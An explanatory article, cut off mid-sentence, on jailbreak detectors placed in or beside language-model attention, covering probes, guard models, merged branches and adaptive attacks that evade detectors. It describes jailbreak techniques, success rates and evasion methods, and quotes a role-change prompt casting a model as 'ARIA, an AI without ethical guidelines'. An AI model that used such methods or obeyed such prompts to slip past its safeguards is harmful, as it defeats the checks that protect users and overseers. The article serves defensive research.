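# Jailbreak defences built into the attention mechanism of language models

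## How attention works and what it means to build a detector into it

A large language model extends a prompt by computing a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picking one, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Developers train the models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with making weapons or breaking into computers. A jailbreak is an input written to get the refused content anyway. Many defences are filters outside the model that check its input and output. Some researchers have instead put the detector in or next to the attention mechanism, the part of the network that carries information from one token to another. There, the detector can use the information that the model computes about a prompt before answering, which an outside filter doesn't have. One concern is that attackers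 can target this detector too.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Suppose a publisher has trained its chatbot for readers of detective novels never to reveal the murderer. When a reader asks outright, the chatbot politely refuses. Another reader asks it to play the retired inspector dictating his memoirs, and it names the murderer. Both readers wanted the same fact, but the memoir request doesn't resemble the requests the publisher trained the chatbot to refuse. This is a jailbreak, and it required no technical skill. Lennart Meincke of the Wharton School, whose group tried persuasion on models from three leading AI companies, makes the same point about real safeguards in Penn Today's *How basic persuasion can bypass AI safeguards*.

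Prompt injection is a different problem from jailbreaking. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to summarise a web page of book reviews, and somebody has hidden a line in the page telling any AI to recommend a particular bookshop. If the summary ends with an advertisement for the shop, the injection has worked. Here the user is the victim, and although recommending a bookshop isn't forbidden, the instruction came from someone with no right to give it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports on the two problems separately, but the border between them is a little blurred because an addition of August 2026 also counts a user's own attempt to get past the higher-priority system message as "direct" prompt injection. A detector that does well on one problem may do badly on the other.

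Current models differ widely in how exposed they are to jailbreaks. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models with 1,000 randomly assembled jailbreaks and 500 guided by experts. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) calls a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one of five domains, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks. Against xAI's Grok 4.5, FAR.AI found 63 universal jailbreaks by random search and 385 with expert guidance. The corresponding counts for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro were 18 and 231. Random search cost about $58 per universal jailbreak for Grok and $278 for Gemini. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and its announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that finding one this way, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000.

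Detectors probably contributed a lot to GPT-5.6 Sol's good result in FAR.AI's tests, which covered its safeguards as a whole. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, against 91.5% for the newer GPT-6 Astra, and credits the gain to better training of the model itself. FAR.AI and OpenAI used different prompts, so the comparison between their results is only suggestive.

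### Self-attention, step by step

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that Ashish Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers. In Llama 2 7B, a small open model from Meta often used in research on jailbreak defences, the list has 4,096 entries.

An attention head has three learned matrices that convert each token's vector into three shorter ones: a query, a key and a value (128 numbers each in Llama 2 7B). The head uses queries and keys to match tokens, while the value holds what a token will pass on to others. To update a token, the head computes the dot product of that token's query with its own key and with the key of every earlier token. It does this by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding up the results. Each dot product is a score, and a high score means a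 good match.

The head then divides every score by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors. Longer vectors give more widely scattered dot products, and without the division a single score would tend to swamp all the others. Next comes the softmax function, which raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These shares are the attention weights. Last, the head adds up the value vectors, each in proportion to its weight. With the queries, keys and values of all tokens stacked into matrices Q, K and V, one row per token, the whole operation is

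softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

In a model that generates text from left to right, a mask removes the scores for later tokens before the softmax. The resulting weights sum to 1, so a token can attend more to one part of the text only by attending less to the rest. A long stretch of harmless text can therefore dilute the attention on a harmful request.

Llama 2 7B has 32 parallel heads in each of its 32 layers, or 1,024 in all. Each layer joins the outputs of its heads, multiplies them by another matrix and adds the result to the token's vector. A small feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, then adds its own output. This running sum is called the residual stream. Because each layer adds to the stream rather than replacing it, information that an early layer computes about a prompt can remain, at least in part, many layers later. The model computes its probabilities for the next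 token from the last token's final vector.

A detector can read the residual stream at some layer, the outputs of individual heads, or the attention weights. Each head produces about half a million attention weights for a 1,000-token prompt, so a detector that uses them has to select a few heads or summarize the weights.

While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a cache so that it does not have to recompute them. For Llama 2 7B at the usual 16-bit precision, the cache takes about half a megabyte of memory per token.

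### Guard models, probes and branches

A guard model is a separate language model that reads the conversation as text and labels it safe or unsafe. It needs memory for its own weights and cache, and it has to process all the text a second time. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which were guard models, added 23% to computation. The company's next version needed about 50% more computation than the first. Anthropic accepted the increase because the older guards judged prompt and answer separately, and attackers had found ways to make each look innocent by itself. The newer guard reads the answer together with the prompt. Red-teamers, who attack a system on its owner's behalf, found 13 serious gaps in 695,000 queries against the older guards and 2 in 226,000 against the newer one.

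A guard model's great advantage is that it works with any hosted model without access to the weights, but it is limited by receiving only text. In *SoK*, a survey of 272 studies that includes its own experiments, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out that outside filters may miss concealed intent, refuse harmless requests and add delay. If the model can use tools, a check on its output may also come too late to prevent a harmful action.

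A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and leaves them unchanged. Cunningham and colleagues use the simplest kind, a linear probe, which gives the probability of harm at token t as

p = σ(Wᵀψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ stands for the activations at that token, from one layer or from several joined end to end. W is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. On one layer of Llama 2 7B, such a probe would have 4,097 learned numbers, compared with nearly seven billion in the model. The probe adds negligible time because the model computes the activations anyway. During training, Cunningham and colleagues average the probe's raw score over a window of consecutive tokens, because otherwise a single isolated high score could flag an entire conversation.

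The final system runs a probe on all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second stage, which combines a probe with a guard model. It uses less than a fortieth of the compute that the newer guard model needed on its own. OpenAI similarly serves GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra with activation classifiers that can stop an answer while the model is still writing it.

If the model has not detected that a coded request is harmful, its activations may contain nothing for a probe to find. Cunningham and colleagues found that probes and guard models seem to pick up partly different signals, so they combined the two. Reading a model's internals also doesn't guarantee an effective defence. In experiments by Hong and colleagues, GradSafe, a detector that reads the model's gradients (how its numbers would shift in training), lowered attack success by only 1.3 percentage points.

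An auxiliary branch also reads the activations, but it sends its output back into the main path, the model's ordinary computation from prompt to next token. A simple merge rule would be

h′ = h + g · b(h)

where h is a token's vector in the residual stream, b(h) the output of the branch, and g a gate, a learned number between 0 and 1. With g near 0 the model runs as it did before. With g near 1 the branch can push the computation towards a refusal. A gate can also do without a branch and scale the output of a head that the model already has.

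Gates of that kind add very little computation, only one multiplication for each number a head outputs. A full branch, with a second attention block of the same size in every layer, would enlarge Llama 2 7B by about a third, since the attention matrices make up about a third of its weights. If the branch had its own keys and values, it would also double the cache. Using narrower heads or adding the branch to only a few layers can make these increases much smaller.

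A branch has access to the same information as a probe in the same place, but its mistakes affect the model's answers directly. When a probe wrongly flags a harmless question, an operator can log the alarm, ask for a second opinion or move the threshold. A branch that makes the same mistake alters the answer, possibly only slightly and without anyone noticing. Hong and colleagues observed a worse effect in their tests of nine defences, which they call backfire. The model sometimes gave a harmful answer with the defence in place and a safe one without it. None of the nine was a merged branch, but a design that changes the computation for every prompt seems at least as liable to backfire.

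### Four questions for any design

The Hidden State Filter (*HSF*; Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a simple example of a probe. Four questions cover most of what matters about it, and they also apply to much more elaborate designs.

- **What does it read?** HSF takes the vectors that the last layer produces for the final tokens of the prompt, between one and eight of them.
- **How did its designers train it?** They used 6,000 harmful and 6,000 harmless questions and left the model frozen, that is, with its original weights fixed. For Mistral, a model with weaker safety training, they added examples of jailbreaks. Harmful and harmless questions formed separate clusters inside three safety-trained models but not inside WizardLM-30B-Uncensored, so the filter apparently depends on a distinction that safety training put there. A filter for one model does not carry over to another.
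- **What does it do when it fires?** It blocks the request before the model writes a word. The prompt still has to pass through the network once, so the saving lies in the answer that the model never generates.
- **Did anyone attack it who knew it was there?** Qian and colleagues report a large drop in the success of six jailbreak methods. All six are older than the filter, and their inventors aimed them at the model alone.

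### Attack success and false alarms

The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. Someone has to decide what counts as harmful, and in most experiments a language model acts as the judge. For a set S of harmful requests, Hong and colleagues write the rate as

ASR = (1/|S|) Σ Y(s)

where Y(s) is 1 if the judge labels the answer to request s as harmful and 0 if not. The number belongs to a particular combination of model, attack, defence, requests and judge. One defence in their tests appeared to help or to hurt depending on which judge scored it. A low rate can also have a dull explanation. Among the models that they ran with full access to the weights, 20.3% of requests drew a harmful answer when asked plainly and none once an attack had rewritten them, in some cases because the model could not make sense of the rewritten version.

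The attack success rate alone is a poor measure of a detector, because a detector that flags every prompt would reduce it to zero and make the model useless. Detectors are therefore also measured by their false positive rate, the share of harmless prompts they flag. Lowering a detector's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more harmless prompts, so a paper that reports only one of these rates doesn't show the tradeoff.

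Even a low false positive rate can be too high, because nearly all prompts are harmless. If 100 out of 100,000 prompts are harmful, a detector that catches 95% of them and flags 1% of the harmless ones will raise 95 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Only about 9% of its alarms will be correct. If the system refuses every flagged prompt, it will refuse more than ten harmless requests for each attack it stops.

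One way to reduce the harm from false alarms is to limit what an alarm triggers. In an earlier two-stage system by Cunningham and colleagues, the first stage could send on about 10% of traffic because an alarm there led only to a closer look. Another way is to greatly reduce the false-alarm rate. At 0.05%, the same detector would raise about 50 false alarms, and two thirds of its alarms would be right. The final system by Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of real traffic, compared with a refusal rate of 0.38% for the first generation.

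A merged branch may not produce alarms that can be counted, so its designers have to measure how often the model now refuses harmless prompts and how well it still does ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues include a crude output filter that cut attack success substantially but also spoiled many open-ended answers, which shows why these measurements are needed.

### What the attacker knows

A static attack is designed without regard to the defence under test, while an adaptive attack targets the defence as well as the model. A detector can catch far more static attacks than adaptive ones, because a static attack may trip it by accident, through some quirk of wording that an informed attacker would remove. There is also a proof, for image classifiers, that detecting manipulated inputs is nearly as hard as classifying them correctly.

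An adaptive attacker may have any level of access to the model. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. With white-box access, the attacker also has the weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the model's output or the detector's score. Hong and colleagues add a gray-box level between the two, where the attacker gets limited signals such as token probabilities. White-box tests represent the worst case for a commercial service but the ordinary situation for a model with public weights. An attacker who runs such a model may not need to fool a probe at all, because they can leave it out.

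Research papers use the word "adaptive" in different ways. *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of many models, applies it to PAIR, a method in which a second language model keeps revising the prompt in response to the target's answers. PAIR needs no knowledge of any particular defence, but if it runs against the protected system, it also searches for prompts that get past the detector. On a scale where 100 is best, Gemini 3 scored 95 and 96 against two collections of fixed attacks and 20 against PAIR, and Grok 4 fell from 97 or more to 23. Claude-4.5 still scored 96 against PAIR.

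Timm and colleagues deliberately left such iterative methods out of their leaderboard, so the clean results there concern static attacks. They also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. In May 2026, however, The Decoder reported that experts at the UK's AI Security Institute had developed one in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request they tested. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, and the institute could not verify the final configuration, so the two results may come from different systems. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 records fast improvement, with a fortyfold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. By then the institute had found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested.

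## A detector branch in image classifiers and how it failed

Detectors inside neural networks are older than chatbots. Some of the early ones were built for image classifiers, which are networks that sort pictures into classes such as "cat" or "truck". By 2013 researchers had found that they could make a classifier mislabel a photograph by changing it too slightly for anyone to notice. They call the altered picture an adversarial example. Attempts to make classifiers label these pictures correctly mostly failed, so several groups tried to detect and reject them instead, which looked easier. One group put its detector inside the classifier.

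### The branch and its training

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, began with an ordinary 32-layer classifier that correctly labelled 91.3% of the test pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten classes. This type of classifier has no attention heads. Its layers slide small filters over the picture, but most of them add their output to a running sum, much as transformer layers do.

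The detector was a small network that branched off the classifier at one layer and used the activations there to estimate the probability that somebody had tampered with the image. It sent nothing back into the classifier, so in today's terms it was a large probe. Metzen and colleagues at Bosch imagined that an alarm would stop a machine from operating autonomously and call in a human.

To train the detector, they froze the classifier and used a known attack to make an altered copy of each of 45,000 training pictures. The detector then learned to tell the originals from the copies. They trained a separate detector for each attack at each strength.

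The detector was right more than 80% of the time against every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and more than 90% of the time against those that pushed it below 10%. Half of the test pictures were altered, so guessing would have scored 50%. However, accuracy alone does not show the false positive rate. If the errors fell equally on both halves, a detector with 90% accuracy would wrongly flag one in ten unaltered pictures.

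The branch worked best at a middle layer against the simpler attacks and at the last attachment point against the strongest. Detectors trained on a strong attack usually recognised weaker ones of a similar kind, but those trained on a weak attack often missed stronger ones. On larger photographs, with a different classifier, accuracy was 85% or more with one exception, an attack on which the detector did no better than chance. Yet a detector trained on a coarser version of that attack reached 78% on the finer one, so the activations did contain a signal that the first detector had not learned to use.

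Metzen and colleagues also tested their detector against an attacker who had the weights and gradients of both the classifier and the detector and tried to fool them together. The attacker could change each colour value, a whole number from 0 to 255, by at most 1. These changes brought the detector close to chance while the classifier got fewer than 30% of the pictures right. They then trained a second detector against an attacker who kept adapting to it during training. This detector's accuracy stayed above 70% however the attacker balanced fooling it against fooling the classifier. This was an improvement, although the detector was tested against the same kind of attacker it was trained on.

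### Ten detectors against informed attackers

Later in 2017, Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection methods, including this one, from seven papers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*. They considered three kinds of attacker: one unaware of the detector, one who knew its type and training method, and one who also had its weights.

They confirmed that the branch caught 99% of the pictures made with simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, still designed without knowledge of the detector, the best detector they managed to train caught 81% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 28% of the ordinary ones. They found the training difficult and sensitive to its settings, so a better-tuned detector might have done somewhat better.

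The attacker with full knowledge defeated the branch completely. The changes to the pictures had to be 34% larger on average than without the detector, but they remained invisible. Keeping the detector secret didn't help much either. In a test on handwritten digits, attackers who had trained a substitute detector on different data got 84% of their pictures past the real one, and 98% when they accepted somewhat larger changes.

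Carlini and Wagner describe only a detector trained on fixed attacks, the version that Metzen and colleagues had themselves already fooled. Carlini and Wagner's experiment therefore does not show how the hardened version would have performed.

None of the other nine methods withstood a fully informed attacker. Schemes that used extra neural network layers as detectors were the least effective. Carlini and Wagner were not surprised, since an attacker who can fool one network can presumably fool two.

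One of the failed detectors had worked for the wrong reason. It relied on a statistical difference between ordinary and attacked pictures in a dataset of handwritten digits. Carlini and Wagner traced the difference to the border of the picture, which is nearly always blank in that dataset and which the usual attacks happened to alter. An attacker could evade the detector by leaving the border alone, and the difference didn't exist in the colour pictures of CIFAR-10.

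The most resistant method ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and checked whether the answers agreed. It still caught 60% of the pictures from the first attack designed with knowledge of the detector, which on its own would have made the defence look fairly robust. A better-designed attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the method forced attackers to make changes about five times as large, but people still couldn't see them.

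Carlini and Wagner drew up rules for anyone who proposes a detector:

- Test it with the strongest attacks known. Success against quick, simple attacks proves little.
- Show that an attacker who knows the detector, and has its weights, also fails.
- Report how many attacks it catches together with its false positive rate, and preferably the share caught when it flags 1% of ordinary inputs.
- Use more than one collection of data, and don't rely on an easy one such as handwritten digits.
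- Publish the code. The designers of seven of the ten methods had not, and Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild them.

### When the informed attack is too weak

Researchers took up the second rule quickly. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that almost no defences came with an adaptive test in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences, nearly all of which had passed such a test, from three leading conferences and circumvented every one without needing new techniques. The designers of twelve of the defences replied and confirmed the results.

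Many of the original tests had been adaptive in name only. Some designers reused someone else's attack on a different defence. Others made their attack so complicated that it no longer worked properly. One detector's designers tested it with an attack that had four simultaneous aims, and their code also departed from the standard method. With a simpler attack, Tramèr and colleagues reduced the classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to zero without ever triggering the detector.

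Another of the thirteen defences is relevant to the question Carlini and Wagner left open, because its designers had hardened their detectors during training, much as Metzen and colleagues had. Tramèr and colleagues expected the defence to hold. They then noticed that the designers had tested it with an attack that tried to fool every detector in the system, although fooling one was enough. At a false positive rate of 5%, an attack aimed at a single detector cut the accuracy of one version from 30% to 11% and of another from 55% to 37%. That 37% was lower than the accuracy of a classifier hardened in the usual way, with no detector. Hardening a detector seems to give some protection, but less than the designers had estimated.

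Detectors, especially those that read activations, are vulnerable because an attacker can often alter a picture so that its activations at an inner layer closely match those of an ordinary picture from another class. A detector at that layer then has little information to tell the two apart. Tramèr and colleagues found this an effective way to evade many detectors.

They advise designing a simple attack by hand for each defence, aiming it at the weakest part, and checking that getting closer to the attack's stated aim also gets closer to fooling the system. They warn against copying their attacks as templates, because for any given attack somebody can build a weak defence that happens to stop it. Automated tools have the same limitation. The best one available had been run on four of the thirteen defences, and on two of those it succeeded only partly, while a hand-made attack succeeded completely.

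Attacks can prove a defence vulnerable but not secure, since an attack may fail only because it was poor. It would therefore help to be able to judge claims about a detector without attacking it.

### Why detection is nearly as hard as classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a robust detector can turn it into a robust classifier, if computing time doesn't matter. A claim about detection can therefore be compared with what the best robust classifiers achieve.

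Here a detector f is a classifier with one extra possible output, "reject". Let x be an ordinary picture with the true label y, and let d measure the distance between two pictures. The detector is robust on x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

- f(x) = y, so it labels the unaltered picture correctly. This rules out a detector that rejects everything.
- For every picture x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε, f(x̂) is either y or "reject".

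A classifier has no "reject" option, so to be robust at a given distance it must give the correct label y to every altered picture within that distance of the original. The theorem states that a detector robust at distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust at distance ε/2, on at least as large a share of pictures.

The new classifier handles a picture x̂, which may or may not be altered, in two steps:

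1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the pictures within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector does not reject. Call it x′ and return its label.

Suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε/2 to get x̂. If the detector labels x̂, the label must be y, because the detector never gives a wrong label to any point within ε of x.

If the detector rejects x̂, the search is certain to find something. The original picture x lies within ε/2 of x̂, and the detector doesn't reject it. The classifier can't tell which of the pictures is the original, but it doesn't need to, because any x′ it finds will do:

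d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The first step is the triangle inequality, which holds for any proper measure of distance and means that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Since x′ is within ε of x, the detector must either label it y or reject it. It didn't reject it, so the label is y. ∎

A common choice in this research is ε = 8/255, with distance measured as the largest change to any colour value. The detector then withstands changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, and the theorem guarantees a classifier that withstands changes of up to 4. If one colour value was 100 in the original picture and the attacker raised it to 104, the search covers the values from 100 to 108 at that point, and 4 steps either side of the attacker's value everywhere else. Each range includes the original value and contains no value more than 8 steps from it.

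Nobody could run this classifier by trying every possibility. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and with nine options for each, the number of candidates has more than 2,900 digits. Tramèr argues that the theorem is still informative, because computing power doesn't seem to be the main limit on robust classifiers. Existing training methods can make a classifier fully robust on the CIFAR-10 pictures it has trained on. It fails on new pictures, which suggests a shortage of data, and the construction needs no data beyond what the detector used. He leaves open whether unlimited computing power could help in some undiscovered way.

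A claim that a detector is 90% accurate at 8/255 should therefore be as surprising as the same claim for a classifier at 4/255. The best classifier known at the time, trained without outside data, reached about 79%.

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors, and the claims made for 12 of them implied classifiers far better than any existing one. One detector supposedly handled 75% of pictures correctly under attacks of a certain size, while the best classifier was correct on only 30% under attacks half that size. Most of the designers had tested against fixed attacks and taken the result as evidence about all attacks. Other researchers had already broken several of the 14, and applying the theorem would have given early warning.

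The theorem also works in reverse. A classifier robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector robust at ε by rejecting any image within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently. Letting a system reject images therefore roughly doubles the size of the changes it can withstand, and does little more. Results for defences with mathematically guaranteed accuracy fit this closely. The best guaranteed accuracy was 39% for a classifier at 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255.

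### From pixels to prompts

Tokens, unlike the colour values of a picture, can't change by tiny amounts, but this alone doesn't stop the theorem from applying to text. The distance between two prompts of equal length could be defined as the number of positions at which their tokens differ. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, so a detector that withstands eight replaced tokens would yield a classifier that withstands four.

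Such a distance has little to do with jailbreaks. The two ways of asking the detective-novel chatbot for the murderer's name have the same purpose but share hardly any words, while adding a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a request. There is no agreed measure that places prompts with the same purpose close together and prompts with different purposes far apart. Even for images, the theorem doesn't cover attacks that paste a small patch onto a picture, because the usual measure of a patch's size violates the triangle inequality.

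There is also no natural limit on how much of a prompt an attacker may change. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position* that image researchers needed a limit because the change has to be small enough to keep the right answer the same. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog makes the classifier output "dog", but this isn't an attack because "dog" is then the right answer. A harmful answer from a language model is unacceptable whatever the prompt, so the attacker can write anything.

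Detection is much closer to classification for jailbreaks than for images. An image detector could reject a tampered picture without working out whether it showed a cat or a dog, but a jailbreak detector has to decide whether a request is harmful, which is already the classification problem. Looking for signs of tampering instead works poorly, because many jailbreaks are fluent, ordinary prose and plenty of harmless users ask for role-play.

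"Harmful" has no formal definition. Rando and colleagues point out that when a model judges which answers are harmful, a defence with a filter similar to that judge can score almost perfectly and still miss every harmful answer the judge misses.

Carlini and Wagner's rules apply to language models better than the theorem does, though the second rule becomes harder to satisfy. An attacker who has an image classifier's weights can use gradients to find a strong attack. Gradients are much less useful with discrete tokens, and human experts still find better attacks than automated methods do. A failed gradient attack is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a language model than for an image classifier. Rando and colleagues, who include both Carlini and Tramèr, believe that progress on defences has become harder to measure as a result. Other researchers have since tested directly whether detectors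 inside language models fail as the 2017 branch did.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that efficient prompt filters cannot work for some language models, because an attacker can easily construct prompts that draw out harmful behaviour and that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. This result depends on the filter's limited computing power, whereas Tramèr's theorem sets computing time aside.

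The proof shows that such models exist, but it doesn't show that the models now in use are among them. It applies to filters that check a prompt before it reaches the model. Ball and colleagues conclude that a system's judgment can't be separated from its intelligence. This conclusion supports having the model itself take part in detection, though it doesn't guarantee that any particular internal detector will work.

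## Added branches that are merged back into the model

A merged branch sends its output back into the main path, unlike the detector branch of 2017. These designs range from one person's spare-time experiment to peer-reviewed papers at leading conferences. The peer-reviewed literature does not seem to include a complete second attention stream for safety, with its own queries, keys and values in every layer, though one design comes fairly close.

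### Two opposed attention heads

*Zero-Shot Alignment*, an April 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an "incongruent attention" adapter for Phi-2, a Microsoft model with 2.7 billion weights. The adapter adds about 4.7 million weights, and Phi-2's own weights stay frozen. It feeds the output vectors of Phi-2's last layer to two added attention heads, just before the model converts those vectors into next-token probabilities.

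The positive head uses softmax in the usual way, while the negative head applies a sigmoid to each score separately. Softmax turns scores of 2, 1 and 0 into weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, which add up to 1. The sigmoid turns the same scores into 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, which add up to 2.11. If all three scores drop by 6, the softmax weights stay the same because they depend only on the differences between scores, but the sigmoid weights fall to 0.018, 0.007 and 0.002. The negative head can therefore attend to many tokens at once or to almost none. Its developer hopes it will pick up information that softmax gives little weight, including signs of harm that the model ignores to carry out an instruction.

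Each head produces a vector, p for the positive head and n for the negative one, and a gate g between 0 and 1 combines them:

v = g·p − (1 − g)·n

The length of v is the "dissonance" score, which the post treats as the main sign of harm. According to the post, v stays small while g is near 0.5 and grows when one head dominates. An example with two-dimensional vectors shows when this is true:

- With p = (3, 4), n = (4, 3) and g = 0.5, v is (−0.5, 0.5) and the dissonance is 0.7.
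- With the same two vectors and g = 0.9, v is (2.3, 3.3) and the dissonance is 4.0.
- With p = (3, 4), n = (−4, 3) and g = 0.5, v is (3.5, 0.5) and the dissonance is 3.5.

In the last case the score is high even though the gate is exactly balanced, because the two heads' outputs point in different directions. The score therefore combines the gate's imbalance with the difference between the heads. Prompt length may also affect it. In an untrained sigmoid head, most attention scores are probably close to zero, so each token gets a weight of about 0.5, and the head sums the tokens' values without dividing by the number of tokens. Unless the code corrects for this, longer prompts will tend to score higher regardless of content.

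### Random weights and a power grid

One experiment in the post used an untrained adapter with random weights. The prompts put the language model in charge of a power grid and told it to cut power to sites that included housing for the elderly, supposedly for maintenance. They did not mention that it was freezing outside. After 17 cycles, a final prompt revealed that 65 people had died. The negative head had given a warning signal in 14 of those 17 cycles. The developer repeated the test on a Qwen model from Alibaba and found a clearer pattern, but the post gives no figures for that test.

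The developer concludes that the architecture alone exposes harm that the model has noticed and discarded. The count of 14 out of 17 is weak support for this, because the post has no matching count for harmless instructions. An adapter that signalled on most prompts regardless of content would have done about as well. Random weights preserve much of the information in a vector, so the score may well vary with the content of the prompt, but they don't determine which variation means harm. A much better test would include harmless instructions of the same length and be repeated with several sets of random weights.

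The first version of the trained adapter subtracted its vector from the model's. When the developer asked how to protect oneself from a witch, the model advised avoiding the person and seeking help from a trusted adult, apparently treating a question about folklore as a report of real danger. Because the adapter can only change the answer and cannot flag a prompt, a false positive can appear as a misguided answer like this one.

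The developer later replaced subtraction with steering, which adds a vector to push the computation in a chosen direction. Steered answers to openly harmful prompts sometimes turn into a professor's lecture to an imaginary student. Sometimes the model just repeats the prompt, which the developer takes as a sign that the adapter is working. Steering looks less encouraging in the one comparison that the post prints at length, where both versions were told that they were now ARIA, an AI without ethical guidelines. Phi-2 alone responded with harmless small talk about homework and jokes, while the steered version produced a list of denials that ended in the word "No" repeated over and over. The average danger score fell from 0.5335 to 0.5328, which the post marks as a success, but the peak rose from 0.95 to 26.

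The post is more careful about a measurement problem. The adapter takes a reading at every token and changes the model's output there, so its reading at the tenth token depends on text that its first nine interventions have influenced. If the model then avoids harm, nobody can tell from that run whether it would have done so without the adapter. The developer compares this to a weather radar that sets off cloud-seeding whenever it detects a storm.

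The problem looks solvable for this design. If the adapter acts only after the last layer, it can influence later activations only through the words the model generates. Running the same text through plain Phi-2 would therefore give the same activations. Running the prompt with steering off would make the adapter an ordinary probe and show what the model does by itself.

The post's only evidence that the adapter defends against jailbreaks is a few prompts. It reports no attack success rate or false positive rate, and no attack by anyone who knew about the adapter. The developer has misplaced the training scripts, but the adapter and many of its outputs are public.

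### A branch at the entrance of a guard model

*Gamma-Guard* (Lv, Zhao and colleagues, EMNLP 2025) adds a branch to a guard model rather than a chatbot. Guard models have the same weakness as the models they protect. Changing a few words of a text or appending some nonsense may change the guard's label from unsafe to safe.

Lv and colleagues first looked for where this goes wrong in Llama Guard, Meta's family of guard models. The altered text already differs from the original in the embedding layer, the table that gives each token its first vector. But the guard's leaning towards "safe" or "unsafe" looks the same for both texts up to layer 27 of 32, then diverges sharply in the last five layers. The attention that had gone to the important words also spreads out over the rest. They therefore chose to make the correction at the start, before the disturbance could grow.

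Their branch takes a token's vector x from the embedding layer and computes

x̃ = x + γ·Δ(x), where Δ(x) = W₂·ReLU(W₁x)

The matrix W₁ reduces the 4,096 numbers in x to 512, ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and W₂ expands the result back to 4,096. This shape is called a bottleneck. The factor γ is one learned number that scales the whole correction. Together, the two matrices have about 4.2 million entries, roughly 0.05% of the weights in an eight-billion-weight guard. Lv and colleagues report that the complete design slows the guard by about 2%.

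The branch also changes attention in later layers. From Δ(x) it computes a correction M for each pair of tokens and adds it to the scores before the softmax:

softmax(QKᵀ / √d + M)

The tanh function keeps every entry of M between −1 and 1, but corrections this small can still change which token gets the most attention. For example, if a meaningless token has a score of 2, the key word of a harmful request has 1 and a third token has 0, the meaningless token gets 67% of the attention. Corrections of −1 to the first token and +1 to the second swap their scores, so the key word gets 67% instead.

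Lv and colleagues start W₂ at zero and γ at either zero or a tiny random value. Δ(x) and every entry of M are therefore zero when training begins, so x̃ equals x and neither part of the branch disturbs the guard. A branch with random weights would at first damage a working model, and training would have to repair the damage before it could achieve anything else. The signal that trains γ is proportional to the branch's output, and the signal that trains W₂ through the embedding correction is proportional to γ. If γ and W₂ both started at exactly zero, that correction would never start to learn, and the tiny random value for γ prevents this.

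Starting γ at zero preserves the guard's behaviour only at the beginning of training. γ doesn't depend on the input, although the paper suggests that it becomes active when the branch detects an attack. After training, γ is constant, so the branch applies the correction γ·Δ(x) to every text, harmless or not. The design also filters out rapid variation in the vectors in the first few layers. This filter doesn't start at zero, so it can alter the computation from the first training step.

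There is also a mathematical argument in the paper that the branch suppresses noise. Suppose an attack moves a vector from x to x + ε, where ε is small. The branch then returns approximately

x + γΔ(x) + (I + γJ)ε

where I is the matrix that leaves a vector unchanged and J describes how Δ responds to small changes. Lv and colleagues infer that the noise shrinks because γJ is limited in size. But if γJ is small, (I + γJ)ε is nearly equal to ε and the noise passes through. To cancel the noise, γJ has to come close to −I, and a branch that squeezes everything through 512 numbers can manage that in at most 512 of 4,096 directions. Only experiments can show whether training achieves enough of this.

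### How Gamma-Guard performed

The training set was small, with 300 ordinary texts and 300 attacked ones, and the guard's own weights stayed frozen. Lv and colleagues then tried twelve attacks on Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3, with 100 examples per attack from each of three public collections. Ten of the twelve date from 2016 to 2020 and were originally ways of fooling text classifiers by replacing words or rewriting sentences. The best known of the newer two is GCG, which uses gradients to find a string of tokens to append to a request. Averaged over the twelve attacks, the guards gave the right verdict this often:

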